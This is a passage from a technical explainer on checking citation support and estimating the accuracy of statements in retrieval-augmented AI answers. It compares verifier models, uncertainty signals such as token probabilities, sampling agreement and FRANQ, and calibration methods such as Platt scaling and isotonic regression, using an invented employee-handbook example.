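Agreement between two strong models is weak evidence that either is right. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 items, they scored 0.83 for agreement with each other on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 0.47 for agreement with the human labels. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports a better match of 0.71 between Qwen3-80B, an open model, and the researchers' own labels for 200 statements. The difference may come from the material as much as from the models. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that checking support remained difficult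 even when the model already had the right legal authority. A team should therefore choose its verifier by testing candidates on labelled examples from its own documents.

### Long sources and several citations

A cited page is often longer than a small verifier can process. The usual solution is to slide a window along the text, score the statement against each window and keep the highest score. Goo and colleagues use windows of 600 characters that start every 300 characters, so a page of 3,000 characters produces nine windows. The overlap ensures that any stretch of up to 300 characters appears whole in at least one window. Goo and colleagues warn against using only the beginning of a passage, because doing so made the share of unsupported citations look several times higher.

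Taking the highest score also makes it easier for a bad citation to pass. If an unsupported statement has a 2% chance of passing in any one window, its chance of passing in at least one of nine independent windows is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. Real windows overlap and are not independent, but longer sources still give the verifier more chances to make a mistake.

Windows can also separate a fact from its qualification. If source 1 mentions "16 weeks of parental leave" near the top and explains further down that only 12 are paid, the first window may score higher than the full page would. *The Warrant Gap* uses the term "undercutter" for evidence that looks supportive on its own but fails once the context is included. A language model with a large context can avoid the problem by reading the whole page at once, but each call costs more.

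When a statement has several citations, the system can score each passage separately and take the highest score as the support for the statement. The revision date would get 0.94 from source 1, despite the 0.21 for source 3. The system should still keep the lower score so that it can flag the citation to source 3.

The highest score is misleading when a statement combines facts from different places, as in the earlier example of the three *Lord of the Rings* running times. Ding and colleagues found a related weakness on ASQA, a dataset whose answers combine several passages. They mixed the passages behind each answer sentence with similar-looking ones from other answers and checked which passage each scorer ranked first. An entailment model ranked one of the right passages first 58.5% of the time, compared with 93.4% for a model that measures similarity of meaning.

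For such statements, the verifier has to read the cited passages together. One joint score does not show which citations contribute, so the system can repeat the test with one passage left out each time. Removing any of the three running times would leave the total unsupported, so all three citations are needed. For the revision date, removing source 3 would change nothing, and source 3 does not support the date by itself, so the system should flag it. The system needs to test each passage alone as well, because when two sources each give the full fact, either could be left out without weakening the support. Each extra passage therefore adds two comparisons, one with the passage alone and one with it left out.

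### Google's check grounding service

Google sells a ready-made version of this procedure. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, a developer sends an answer and up to 200 source texts of up to 10,000 characters each, which Google calls "facts". The service treats each sentence as a single claim and returns the source texts that support it. Google says it responds in under half a second, which is fast enough to check an answer before the user sees it.

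A sentence that is only partly supported counts as unsupported. Google gives the example "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975", which has the right founders but the wrong year. Under this rule, the service should reject the handbook statement about 16 weeks of paid leave. The strict rule offsets some of the risk of not splitting sentences, but it also means that one wrong detail in a long sentence removes the citation for the rest of the sentence.

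Google illustrates the output with two texts about the film *Titanic*:

| Answer | Overall score | Result for the second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It was released in 1997." | 0.99 | One citation |
| "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" | 0.54 | No citation |

The overall score is roughly the share of claims that have support, so an answer with one supported sentence out of two scores near a half. To flag individual sentences, developers have to turn on a separate score for each claim. The service also identifies sentences that need no check, such as "Here is what I found."

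The first row also shows that a citation can be wrong even when the score is high. In Google's sample output, the sentence about the release year cites the second text, which describes the ship's voyage and sinking, but only the first text gives the year, 1997. This may be a mistake in the documentation, but a reader who followed the citation could not confirm the year, just as a reader who opened source 3 could not confirm the handbook's revision date.

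A "citation threshold" sets how strong a match must be before Google's service attaches a citation. The default is 0.6, and a higher value gives fewer but stronger citations. If a developer applied the 0.6 cutoff to the illustrative handbook scores, the bad paid-leave citation would pass with its score of 0.62. Scores from different verifiers are not interchangeable, so a cutoff that suits this service may be wrong for another model.

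The service finds its own citations and does not take the answer's existing ones as input. To check existing citations, a developer can send one statement and one cited passage at a time, or send all the sources and compare the service's citations with those in the answer.

### How much verifiers disagree

Two verifiers can be equally good at ranking citations and still flag very different numbers of them. Goo and colleagues showed this in July 2026 by testing five verifiers on 208 claim-abstract pairs from SciFact. Recall is the share of supported claims that a verifier accepted, and specificity, or catch rate, is the share of unsupported claims that it rejected.

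| Verifier | Type | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AttrScore-3B* | Small attribution model | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| *OpenScholar* post-hoc judge | Citation check from a research assistant | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted language model | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| *RAGAS* | Evaluation toolkit | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| *DeBERTa-NLI* | Entailment model | 0.25 | 0.97 |

*AttrScore-3B* accepted nearly all the good citations but missed almost half of the bad ones. *DeBERTa-NLI* caught 97% of the bad ones but also rejected three quarters of the good ones. Yet their AUCs were similar, at 0.88 for *AttrScore-3B* and 0.90 for *DeBERTa-NLI*. GPT-4o scored 0.87, and the margins of error overlap. The other two verifiers give only yes-or-no verdicts in this test, so they have no comparable figure. The three verifiers with AUCs therefore rank citations about equally well and differ mainly in how strict their thresholds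 are for accepting one. If a developer adjusted those thresholds so that each verifier caught the same share of bad citations, the three would wrongly flag similar numbers of good ones. Goo and colleagues chose *AttrScore-3B* because it is cheap to run.

Strictness also explains most of the spread between 3% and 18% in the unsupported rates described earlier. On any one set of answers, the strictest verifier's rate was three to six times the most lenient verifier's. Much of that difference came from good citations being wrongly flagged. The lowest rate may be too low, because *AttrScore-3B* misses many bad citations.

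The SciFact results also transfer poorly to real answers. *DeBERTa-NLI* rejected 75% of the supported claims in SciFact but flagged only 18% of 300 citations sampled from AI research assistants' answers, presumably because the statements in those answers were closer to the wording of their sources. A false flag rate measured on a benchmark can therefore be several times too high for the system a team runs.

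The verifiers did not even flag the same citations. On the sample of 300, their agreement about what to flag was between 0.27 and 0.30, on a measure that is 1 when two verifiers flag exactly the same items and 0 when they have none in common. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Pair of verifiers | Flagged by the first | Flagged by the second | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AttrScore-3B* and GPT-4o | 13 | 20 | 5 |
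| *AttrScore-3B* and *DeBERTa-NLI* | 13 | 53 | 9 |
| GPT-4o and *DeBERTa-NLI* | 20 | 53 | 11 |

The verifiers agreed much more on which citations were fine, with values of 0.90 to 0.96, but high agreement is easier when most citations pass. The sample has no human labels, so nobody knows which verifier was right about the disputed cases. Goo and colleagues instead use human-labelled examples to set a threshold with a catch rate that is guaranteed if the examples resemble the citations to be checked.

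Judges newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, appear to be better at catching errors but still reject many good citations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, on 624 pairs of claims and web sources. The researchers had inserted errors into about 60% of the claims. The judges rejected roughly 86% of the claims with the subtlest changes, such as a wrong attribution or an understated number, and nearly all of the claims whose meaning had been reversed. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the supported claims, depending on the model.

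More expensive judge models were not reliably better at assessing factual support. The most expensive cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the models' F1 scores, which ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, were too close to distinguish statistically. The test used one artificial report in which only 18% of citations supported their statements, so results may differ for ordinary answers. Two of the eight judges had also helped produce the reference labels, although a person reviewed every label.

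*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) likewise found that the measured support for clinical claims changed when a different model scored the same outputs. Anyone who reports a failure rate should therefore name the verifier and its threshold. A flag from a strict verifier is best understood to mean that the verifier could not confirm the citation.

### Moving a citation to a better passage

When a cited passage doesn't support a statement, another document in the collection sometimes does. Before showing a flag, a system can look for a better passage and move the citation there. Goo and colleagues tested several ways of finding better passages, using 1,375 questions about research papers for which people had marked the supporting text.

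| Method | Right passage ranked first |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 language models | 74–76% |
| BM25 | 69% |
| *AttrScore-3B* | 58% |
| Qwen3.6 language models | 51–52% |
| Random choice | 3% |

BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It needs no language model, and overall it did nearly as well as the best one tested. It does worse when the answer paraphrases the passage. In the quarter of cases where the answer and the right passage shared the fewest words, BM25 succeeded 30% of the time and the better Gemma model 53%.

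BM25 also can't distinguish support from contradiction, because a passage that contradicts a statement tends to use the same words as one that supports it. For the claim that paid leave starts on the first day, it would rank a page headed "No paid leave before six months" near the top. Goo and colleagues therefore have the verifier check the proposed passage before they move the citation.

In one example, an answer says that certain attacks can identify leaks of sensitive information, but the cited passage says only that some models train on sensitive data. BM25 found another passage in the collection that describes such an attack, the verifier accepted it, and the system changed the citation but left the sentence unchanged.

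Such repairs are uncommon. For most citations in real answers that were actually unsupported, none of the available passages supported the statement. In the handbook, the revision date already has a good citation to source 1, so the system could remove the one to source 3. The claims about 16 paid weeks and first-day eligibility have no supporting page, so moving their citations would not help.

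## How does a system estimate whether a statement is accurate?

A system can estimate whether a statement is true by combining the statement's support score with signals from the language model that wrote the answer, such as the probability the model gave to its own words or whether it repeats the answer when asked again.

### Why support does not settle the matter

Some detectors treat support and truth as the same thing. The one in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) rates an answer accurate if the retrieved passages support it and inaccurate otherwise. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2026) argues against this definition. In its data, 91% of the statements written by Llama 3B, a small open model, were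 true, but the passages supported only 37%. Only 5.8% were false, so if a system had flagged every unsupported statement, at most about 9% of the flagged statements would have been false.

This gap is exaggerated because the model was instructed to take half its details from the passages and half from its own knowledge. An assistant restricted to its documents would presumably write fewer unsupported statements.

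The opposite error occurs when a passage is wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible but false dates, names and places. The support score then identified wrong answers no better than chance, because an answer that copied a false date was well supported by its passage. It got −0.03 on a measure where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one.

### What each signal requires

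| Signal | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each word fragment | Almost none |
| Token probabilities without the passages | A model that can score existing text | One more pass over the answer |
| Agreement across samples | Text output only | Several more answers, and a check of each statement against each answer |
| Entropy over meanings | Text output only | Several more answers, and comparisons between them |
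| Stated confidence | Text output only | Usually one short question per statement |
| Classifier on attention or activations | The model's internal values | Labelled training examples, then little work per answer |

Companies that sell access to closed models often hide the token probabilities and almost always hide the internal values. A team that uses such a model may have to rely on the methods that need only text.

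### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that it writes. The simplest signal multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that make up a statement *c*:

p(*c*) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token *n*)

The model calculates each token's probability from the question, the passages and the text so far. A statement's score is the product of these probabilities, so long statements get low scores even if the model is fairly sure of every word. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.66, while twenty give 0.12. In one of Fadeeva and colleagues' examples, a true statement about when chestnuts ripen scored 0.0000027.

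Averaging the probabilities removes the effect of length, but a low average may only mean that the same fact has several natural wordings. A variant called claim-conditioned probability tests whether the model's alternatives to the important words would change the meaning. In Fadeeva and colleagues' timings, this added 1.7 seconds to the 2.2 seconds needed to generate an answer, while multiplying the probabilities added less than 0.1 seconds.

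Retrieved passages can also raise the probabilities. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) examined three models on questions they could answer correctly with or without passages. Relevant passages significantly raised the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in 7 of 12 tests. The same effect can make a copied error look certain. If the handbook still gives an abolished six-month rule, the model will assign a high probability to "six" because the word appears in the retrieved text.

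Fadeeva and colleagues avoid this problem by removing the passages and running the same tokens through the model again. The new probabilities reflect only what the model learned in training. For Llama 3B's unsupported statements, these probabilities separated true from false with an AUC of 0.67, while the support score had an AUC of 0.48, about the same as guessing. The method is of little use for private documents, though. If the handbook was not in the training data, the model has not learned the company's leave policy, so the probabilities mostly reflect how ordinary the statement sounds.

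### Agreement across repeated answers

A system can ask the model the same question several times, with a setting that adds randomness, and count how many of the new answers support the statement. If four out of five do, the statement scores 0.8.

Checking statements uses far more tokens than writing the extra answers. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) report in *IUQ* that writing five long answers about a topic took 1,331 tokens on average, while checking the statements in all five against every answer took about 135,600. A system that checks only the answer it displays would need roughly a fifth as many tokens for checking.

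Short answers cost less to check because a program can count how often the most common one appears. *AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) did this with three samples per question from Claude Haiku, a closed model, at an estimated cost of $0.86 for 200 questions.

Entropy over meanings, or semantic entropy, measures how widely the sampled answers differ. The system groups answers that mean the same thing and computes

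*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose the handbook assistant answers "How many weeks of parental leave are paid?" ten times, and seven answers mean 12 weeks while three mean 16. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed, however differently the model worded them. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) lists the entailment model that compares the answers as a separate cost.

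Entropy describes the whole set of answers, so it can't show which one is right. Both "12 weeks" and "16 weeks" would get 0.61 here, whereas simple agreement would give them 0.7 and 0.3. Entropy also suits short answers better than long ones, which rarely match in every detail. On four sets of short factual questions, its AUC for Llama 3B ranged from 0.73 to 0.86.

Neither method can detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Fan and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B about Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Three of five answers supported the false statement that Byrne is an Irish architect, so the statement scored 0.6. In one of the answers, the model also invented a firm, a landmark tower and two awards.

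Answering from documents makes this problem worse because all the sampled answers use the same passages. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether pregnant women can drink coffee. One retrieved passage says coffee is safe, and another warns against drinking too much. A model that relies on the first can give a confident but incomplete answer, and asking it again may not reveal the omission.

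Irrelevant passages are less misleading because they tend to lower the model's certainty as well as its accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, adding ten random documents to the ten that a search had found. Accuracy and certainty both fell for most retrieval methods on two of the three datasets. They changed little on the third, where the model already did well without any documents.

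*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) scores statements using a network that links each statement to every sampled answer that supports it. Simple agreement counts a statement's links. The paper's best measure, closeness centrality, uses the average distance from the statement to everything else in the network, so a statement scores higher if it appears in answers that share many other statements. With GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, closeness centrality raised the AUC on biographies from 0.80–0.85 to 0.84–0.90. The advantage was smaller in Fan and colleagues' later tests, which used mostly newer models. Closeness averaged 0.841 on biographies, against 0.833 for simple agreement, and did slightly worse than simple agreement on general topics.

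### Questioning the model about each statement

Interrogative uncertainty, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, looks for mistakes that several samples share. A long answer rarely contradicts itself, because the model writes each sentence to fit the ones before it. Once it has called Byrne an architect, it goes on to describe an architect's career. The method therefore tests each statement outside the answer:

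1. The model writes up to three questions that the statement answers.
2. It answers each question three times in a new session, without seeing the original answer.
3. It estimates, as a percentage, how far the new answers contradict the statement and those before it.
4. The system combines the result with agreement across samples. A contradicted statement also lowers the scores of later statements, by an amount that shrinks with distance.

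When asked separately about Byrne's profession, the model output "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. Its contradiction ratings for these answers were 50%, 100% and 100%, which average 83%, so the architect statement received a consistency score of 0.17. The 50% rating was for the answer that agreed with the statement, which shows that the model's contradiction ratings contain errors.

Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 general topics. The average AUC was 0.864 on biographies, compared with 0.841 for the best alternative, and 0.740 on general topics, compared with 0.723. The gain depended on the model, and there was none for GPT-4o on biographies.

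The method used 47.3% more tokens than the network method, but the increase would be larger in a live system. The total included the tokens that the researchers spent checking statements against Wikipedia to score the experiment. Without that step, the extra questions increase token use by about 81%.

The tests also involved no retrieved passages. If a company asked the separate questions without the handbook, the model would have to guess, and its guesses could contradict accurate statements. If the company supplied the handbook, the model would repeat any wrong answer it had taken from an outdated page.

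### Stated confidence

The method that takes the least compute for a closed model is to prompt it for a confidence score. The model can output a score for each statement as it lists the statements in its answer, or the system can prompt it about each one afterwards. In a related method, P(True), the system prompts the model to judge whether a statement is true and uses the probability of a "true" reply. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the system repeats the prompt and uses the share of "true" replies.

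Jiang and colleagues compared these methods using the same three models and two datasets:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Confidence given while listing statements | 0.50–0.57 |
| P(True) | 0.57–0.76 |
| Confidence given afterwards | 0.62–0.75 |
| Agreement across 5 or 10 samples | 0.74–0.85 |

The first method did about as well as guessing. Adding the stated confidence to the agreement score helped in most settings, partly by breaking ties. With five samples, the agreement score has only six possible values, so many statements tie. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

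A model that has learned something false will usually state high confidence in it. Developers should also be careful about showing a model confidence numbers before it answers. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B misleading confidence numbers, its accuracy fell with most retrieval methods, even though the documents had not changed.

### Attention and internal activations

Teams that run an open model themselves can use its internal signals, such as attention, which is the weight the model places on each earlier token when it writes the next one. If the model places little weight on the passages from the documents while writing a statement, the statement may be made up.

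*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German research organisation Fraunhofer and the carmaker Volkswagen, uses attention in the second of two stages. The first stage keeps only retrieved passages that reach a minimum search score, which is set using examples with known sources so that, under certain assumptions, about 90% of correct passages pass. Geissler and colleagues also describe this as a 90% chance that any passage that passes is from the right source, but the threshold does not guarantee that.

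Filtering helped only when the search worked well. With Llama-3-8B, filtering raised the share of answers that a GPT-3.5 judge rated consistent from 53.0% to 59.5% on a set of experts' questions. On two sets of finance questions, the share fell from 65.3% to 49.7% and from 59.7% to 49.5%. In the worse of these, the filter rejected all ten passages for 39% of the questions, leaving the model no passages to use.

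The second stage measures how much attention the model gives to each passage. For passage *cᵢ* out of *K* passages, Geissler and colleagues compute

lookback ratio = *K* × *A*(*cᵢ*) / (*A*(context) + *A*(output))

where *A* is the average attention per token. They average the ratio over the whole answer, separately for every attention unit in the model. A simple classifier then turns these numbers into one score from 0 to 1, after training on answers that the GPT-3.5 judge had labelled.

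The best AUC was 0.77 when the test questions came from the same group of datasets as the training questions, and it dropped by up to 16% on other groups. AUC measures how well a score separates inconsistent answers from consistent ones, so the abstract is wrong to present the 77% as the chance of detecting an inconsistent answer. The score applies to the whole answer, so it can't show which statement is wrong.

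A version that included attention to the question and the general instructions reached 0.82. Geissler and colleagues still recommend the weaker version, because the stronger one may have learned shortcuts, such as that finance questions often get wrong answers. A flag based on such a shortcut would give the reader no information about the statement itself.

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the retrieved documents influence each token, including influence that passes through earlier tokens, and marks stretches of text where that influence is weak. In principle, this could locate the word "paid" in the false statement about 16 weeks of paid leave. However, both methods look for text that does not come from the documents, so a statement copied from an outdated page would not be flagged.

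### Combining the signals

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. Kamthan gives a weight of 0.7 to the model's certainty, 0.25 to how clearly the search separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones, and 0.05 to the similarity between the answer and the passages. Similarity gets little weight because it did not predict whether short answers were right. The weighted sum's AUC ranged from 0.60 for a very small open model to 0.73 for Claude Haiku. These figures may be optimistic because the study was small and Kamthan adjusted the formula based on its results.

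A weighted sum treats a signal the same way whether or not the passages support the statement. Fadeeva and colleagues' method, FRANQ, estimates the two cases separately. They call a statement faithful if the retrieved passages, taken together, support it. Every statement is either faithful or not, so the law of total probability gives

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true if unfaithful)

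Suppose the handbook assistant writes "Adoptive parents also qualify", and the closest passage mentions only "new parents". In this invented case, the chance that the passage supports the statement is 0.7. Past checks show that 95% of supported statements and 40% of unsupported ones are true. The estimate is then

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.665 + 0.12 = 0.785

If the chance of support were only 0.2, the estimate would fall to 0.51, still well above 0.2 because many unsupported statements are true. If the handbook were so out of date that only 60% of supported statements were true, the original estimate of 0.785 would fall to 0.54.

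FRANQ fills in the three parts of the formula for each statement. AlignScore, a small verifier, estimates the chance that the statement is faithful. For long answers, the other two parts are the product of the token probabilities, computed once with the passages and once without them. For short answers, FRANQ uses semantic entropy if the statement is faithful. Otherwise, it uses a similar measure that estimates how many different meanings the sampled answers contain.

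The raw products are far too small to be probabilities, so FRANQ converts them using labelled examples, with one conversion for faithful statements and another for unfaithful ones. Fadeeva and colleagues give these results for three statements by Llama 3B:

| Statement | True? | P(faithful) | P(true if faithful) | P(true if unfaithful) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chestnuts take 10–30 days to ripen in late August and September | Yes | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
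| RAM is a volatile memory technology | Yes | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| In type 1 diabetes, the body resists insulin or makes too little | No | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

FRANQ handled the RAM and diabetes statements well. The passages did not include the fact that RAM is volatile, but the model had learned it in training. The diabetes statement applied the passages' description of type 2 to type 1. The chestnut result is less convincing. That statement is true and a passage supports it almost word for word, but it scored lower than the unsupported RAM statement, probably because its long wording made the product of probabilities tiny. A system that flagged every statement scoring below 0.7 would flag it.

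### How well FRANQ works

Fadeeva and colleagues tested FRANQ on long answers to 76 questions. They took the 44 questions that had produced the most errors in an existing benchmark, and GPT-4 wrote the other 32. Four small models answered each question using three retrieved passages. GPT-4o with web search labelled the statements, and people rechecked those labelled false or unverifiable.

The table shows the share of flagged statements that are false, averaged as the system flags more statements to catch more of the false ones. Random flagging would score about 0.05 to 0.06.

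| Model | FRANQ | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.140 | 0.124 (classifier trained on all the signals) |
| Falcon 3B | 0.173 | 0.162 (claim-conditioned probability) |
| Llama 8B | 0.081 | 0.102 (highest uncertainty at any one token) |
| Gemma 4B | 0.090 | 0.112 (token probabilities without the passages) |

FRANQ was better than chance on all four models but beat the best alternative on only two. Even at its best, most of its flags would be false. A version with one shared conversion did much better on Gemma, at 0.150, but was worse than chance on Llama 8B. A team could not have known in advance which version to choose.

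Errors in the labels add to the doubt. In a sample of 100 statements from Llama 3B, people found ten false ones, and the final labels marked six of them as true. In a sample of 76 from Falcon, the labels correctly marked all five false statements as false.

FRANQ's results were more consistent on short answers. Across four sets of factual questions, it had the highest average score for all four models tested, but its lead over the best alternative was only 0.002 to 0.022. Its AUC for Llama 3B was 0.80, compared with 0.64 on long answers.

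FRANQ also performed well when half the passages contained false facts, scoring 0.48 on the ranking measure, compared with −0.03 for the support score. For this test, however, Fadeeva and colleagues changed the signal for faithful statements to the model's token probabilities when it isn't given the passages. A team would need to suspect its documents before making that change, and the change would help only if the model had learned the right answer in training.

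FRANQ takes fairly little compute to run. It added 1.7 seconds to the 2.2 seconds Llama 3B took to answer, though the published timings exclude the signals that need repeated answers. About 300 labelled statements were enough for long answers and 120 for short ones.

A further test suggests that the method could be simplified by replacing the signal for faithful statements with a constant. On long answers, this lowered the ranking score only from 0.215 to 0.213. The choice of signal for unfaithful statements mattered much more, with scores ranging from about 0.11 to 0.22.

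The best of those signals is the least suitable for private documents such as the handbook, because the model learned nothing about the company in training. Instead, a team could have people check a sample of supported and unsupported statements, then use the rate of true statements in each group for the two parts of the formula. It could also measure the rate separately for recently revised pages and old ones, since outdated pages are the main reason a supported statement would be false.

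## When can a score be read as a probability?

A score of 0.62 can be read as a probability if about 62% of the items that receive it turn out to be accurate. A team can test this by having people check a sample of scored items and comparing their findings with the scores. What the probability refers to depends on what people check. It is the chance that a citation is accurate if they check whether passages support statements, or the chance that a statement is accurate if they check whether statements are true.

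### Ranking and calibration

In an invented example, people check 300 citations that a verifier has scored:

| Average score | Citations checked | Accurate | Gap between score and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 96 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 45 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 100 | 6 | 0.09 |

The AUC figures in earlier sections, which many papers call AUROC, measure ranking. With ties counting as half, the formula is:

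AUROC = P(*s*⁺ > *s*⁻) + ½ P(*s*⁺ = *s*⁻)

Here *s*⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen accurate item and *s*⁻ is the score of a randomly chosen inaccurate one. The 147 accurate and 153 inaccurate citations form 22,491 pairs. If every citation has its group's average score, the accurate citation scores higher in 18,534 pairs and ties in 3,423, so the AUROC is 0.90.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from the observed rates. It divides the items into groups by score and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

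ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − average scoreₖ|

where *n*ₖ is the number of items in group *k* and *N* is the total. In the example, it is (0.01 + 0.15 + 0.09) / 3, or about 0.083.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score *pᵢ* and the outcome *yᵢ*, which is 1 for an accurate item and 0 for an inaccurate one:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

It comes to 0.124 here, and lower is better.

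A verifier can do well on one measure and badly on another. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.90, because the order stays the same, but would raise the calibration error to 0.217. A program that gave every citation 0.49, the overall share of accurate ones, would have a calibration error of zero, but it would be useless for flagging because it couldn't tell citations apart. Its AUROC would be 0.5, and its Brier score would be 0.25, twice the verifier's. A low calibration error is therefore little evidence that a verifier can flag bad citations unless its AUROC or Brier score is also good.

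### Turning scores into probabilities

The simplest correction replaces each score with the accuracy of its group. Applied to the handbook citations, it gives the estimates in the fourth column:

| Statement | Source | Support score | Group accuracy | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks of paid leave | Source 1 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Applies from the first day | Source 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
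| Revised in 2025 | Source 1 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Revised in 2025 | Source 3 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The citation for 16 weeks of paid leave had looked more likely to be good than bad, but now looks slightly more likely to be bad.

Group accuracy is a crude correction. It gives the same estimate to scores of 0.08 and 0.21, and a tiny change in score can move a citation into another group. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve instead:

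*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × logit(*s*) + *b*)), where logit(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

A program finds the *a* and *b* that make the observed labels most probable. A larger *a* pushes estimates away from the middle, and changing *b* shifts them all up or down. For the three groups, *a* is about 1.26 and *b* is about −0.67, which gives the last column of the table. A simpler version, temperature scaling, fixes *b* at zero and adjusts only *a*.

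Isotonic regression requires only that a higher score never gets a lower estimate. It fits the labels as closely as possible with a step function that never decreases, merging neighbouring groups whose rates are out of order. Suppose the team checked another 100 citations with scores of about 0.7 and found 40 accurate. That is fewer than the 45 in the group at 0.6, so isotonic regression would merge the two groups and give both an estimate of 0.425. Without this added group, the original three are already in order, so their rates would stay the same.

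Platt scaling needs few labels because it estimates only two numbers, but it works badly if the true relationship between score and probability doesn't match the shape of the curve it fits. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how many labels it took to cut one model's calibration error by at least 35%. Temperature scaling needed 10 labelled items for each type of decision, Platt scaling 20, group accuracy 40 and isotonic regression 80. With 320 items, Platt scaling reached an error of 0.046, while temperature scaling had levelled off at 0.078.

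In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) calibrated a verifier that compares claims with scientific databases. Its score is the share of checked claims that pass. They fitted two corrections on 484 answers and tested them on another 484. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.111 to 0.060, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.088. The Brier score fell only from 0.121 to 0.111. Most answers had few checkable claims, so the score had few possible values, and no correction could separate answers with the same score.

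*R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) combines several signals in one correction. Its fact-checking program retrieves Wikipedia passages and chooses among 16 candidate verdicts. It then uses logistic regression, which fits the same kind of curve as Platt scaling but with more inputs, to estimate the chance that the chosen verdict is right. The inputs include the verifier's score, the agreement among candidates, and whether the chosen candidate cited the passages that best support the claim. Without the regression, the Brier score worsened from 0.083 to 0.161.

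### Why a correction may fail on other material

A correction to a verifier's scores is based on how often items with a given score were accurate in one collection. The same verifier may give a score of 0.6 to citations that are right 45% of the time in a handbook but 20% of the time in long contracts. A correction learned from the handbook would then overstate the accuracy of the contract citations.

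*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a simple example of a calibration failure that is easy to miss. In one domain, half the items score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and both scores match the observed accuracy. In a second domain, the scores are distributed the same way, but 75% of the items scored 0.25 are accurate and only 25% of those scored 0.75 are. Overall accuracy is 50% in both domains, so a team that compared only average accuracy and the distribution of scores would miss the second domain's calibration error of 0.5. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee good calibration in a new domain without either labels from that domain or an assumption about how the domains are related.

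Their experiment used eight small models as judges of answers in eight domains, including arithmetic, summarization and programming. They fitted corrections on 24 items from one domain and tested them on another, for 448 combinations of judge, fitting domain and test domain. The harm rate is the share of combinations in which the correction worsened the Brier score.

| Correction | Labels used | Harm rate | ECE afterwards |
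|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 0.393 |
| Platt scaling | 24 from another domain | 34% | 0.371 |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from another domain | 33% | 0.349 |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from another domain | 13% | 0.281 |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | 12% | 0.257 |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | 9% | 0.254 |

The small samples make each result noisy, but they alone don't explain the failures, because Platt scaling did much better with 16 local labels than with 24 from elsewhere. One stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same pattern. Its original scores were better than those of the small judges, but Platt corrections fitted on labels from elsewhere made them worse on average, while 16 local labels improved them. Even so, an error of 0.25 is far too high to read the resulting numbers as probabilities.

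In *Pinocchio* (2026), Platt scaling with about 100 local labels cut the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050 on domains that the estimator had never seen. The estimator's ranking was also worse on those domains, and Platt scaling could not fix this because it keeps the order of the scores and therefore the AUROC.

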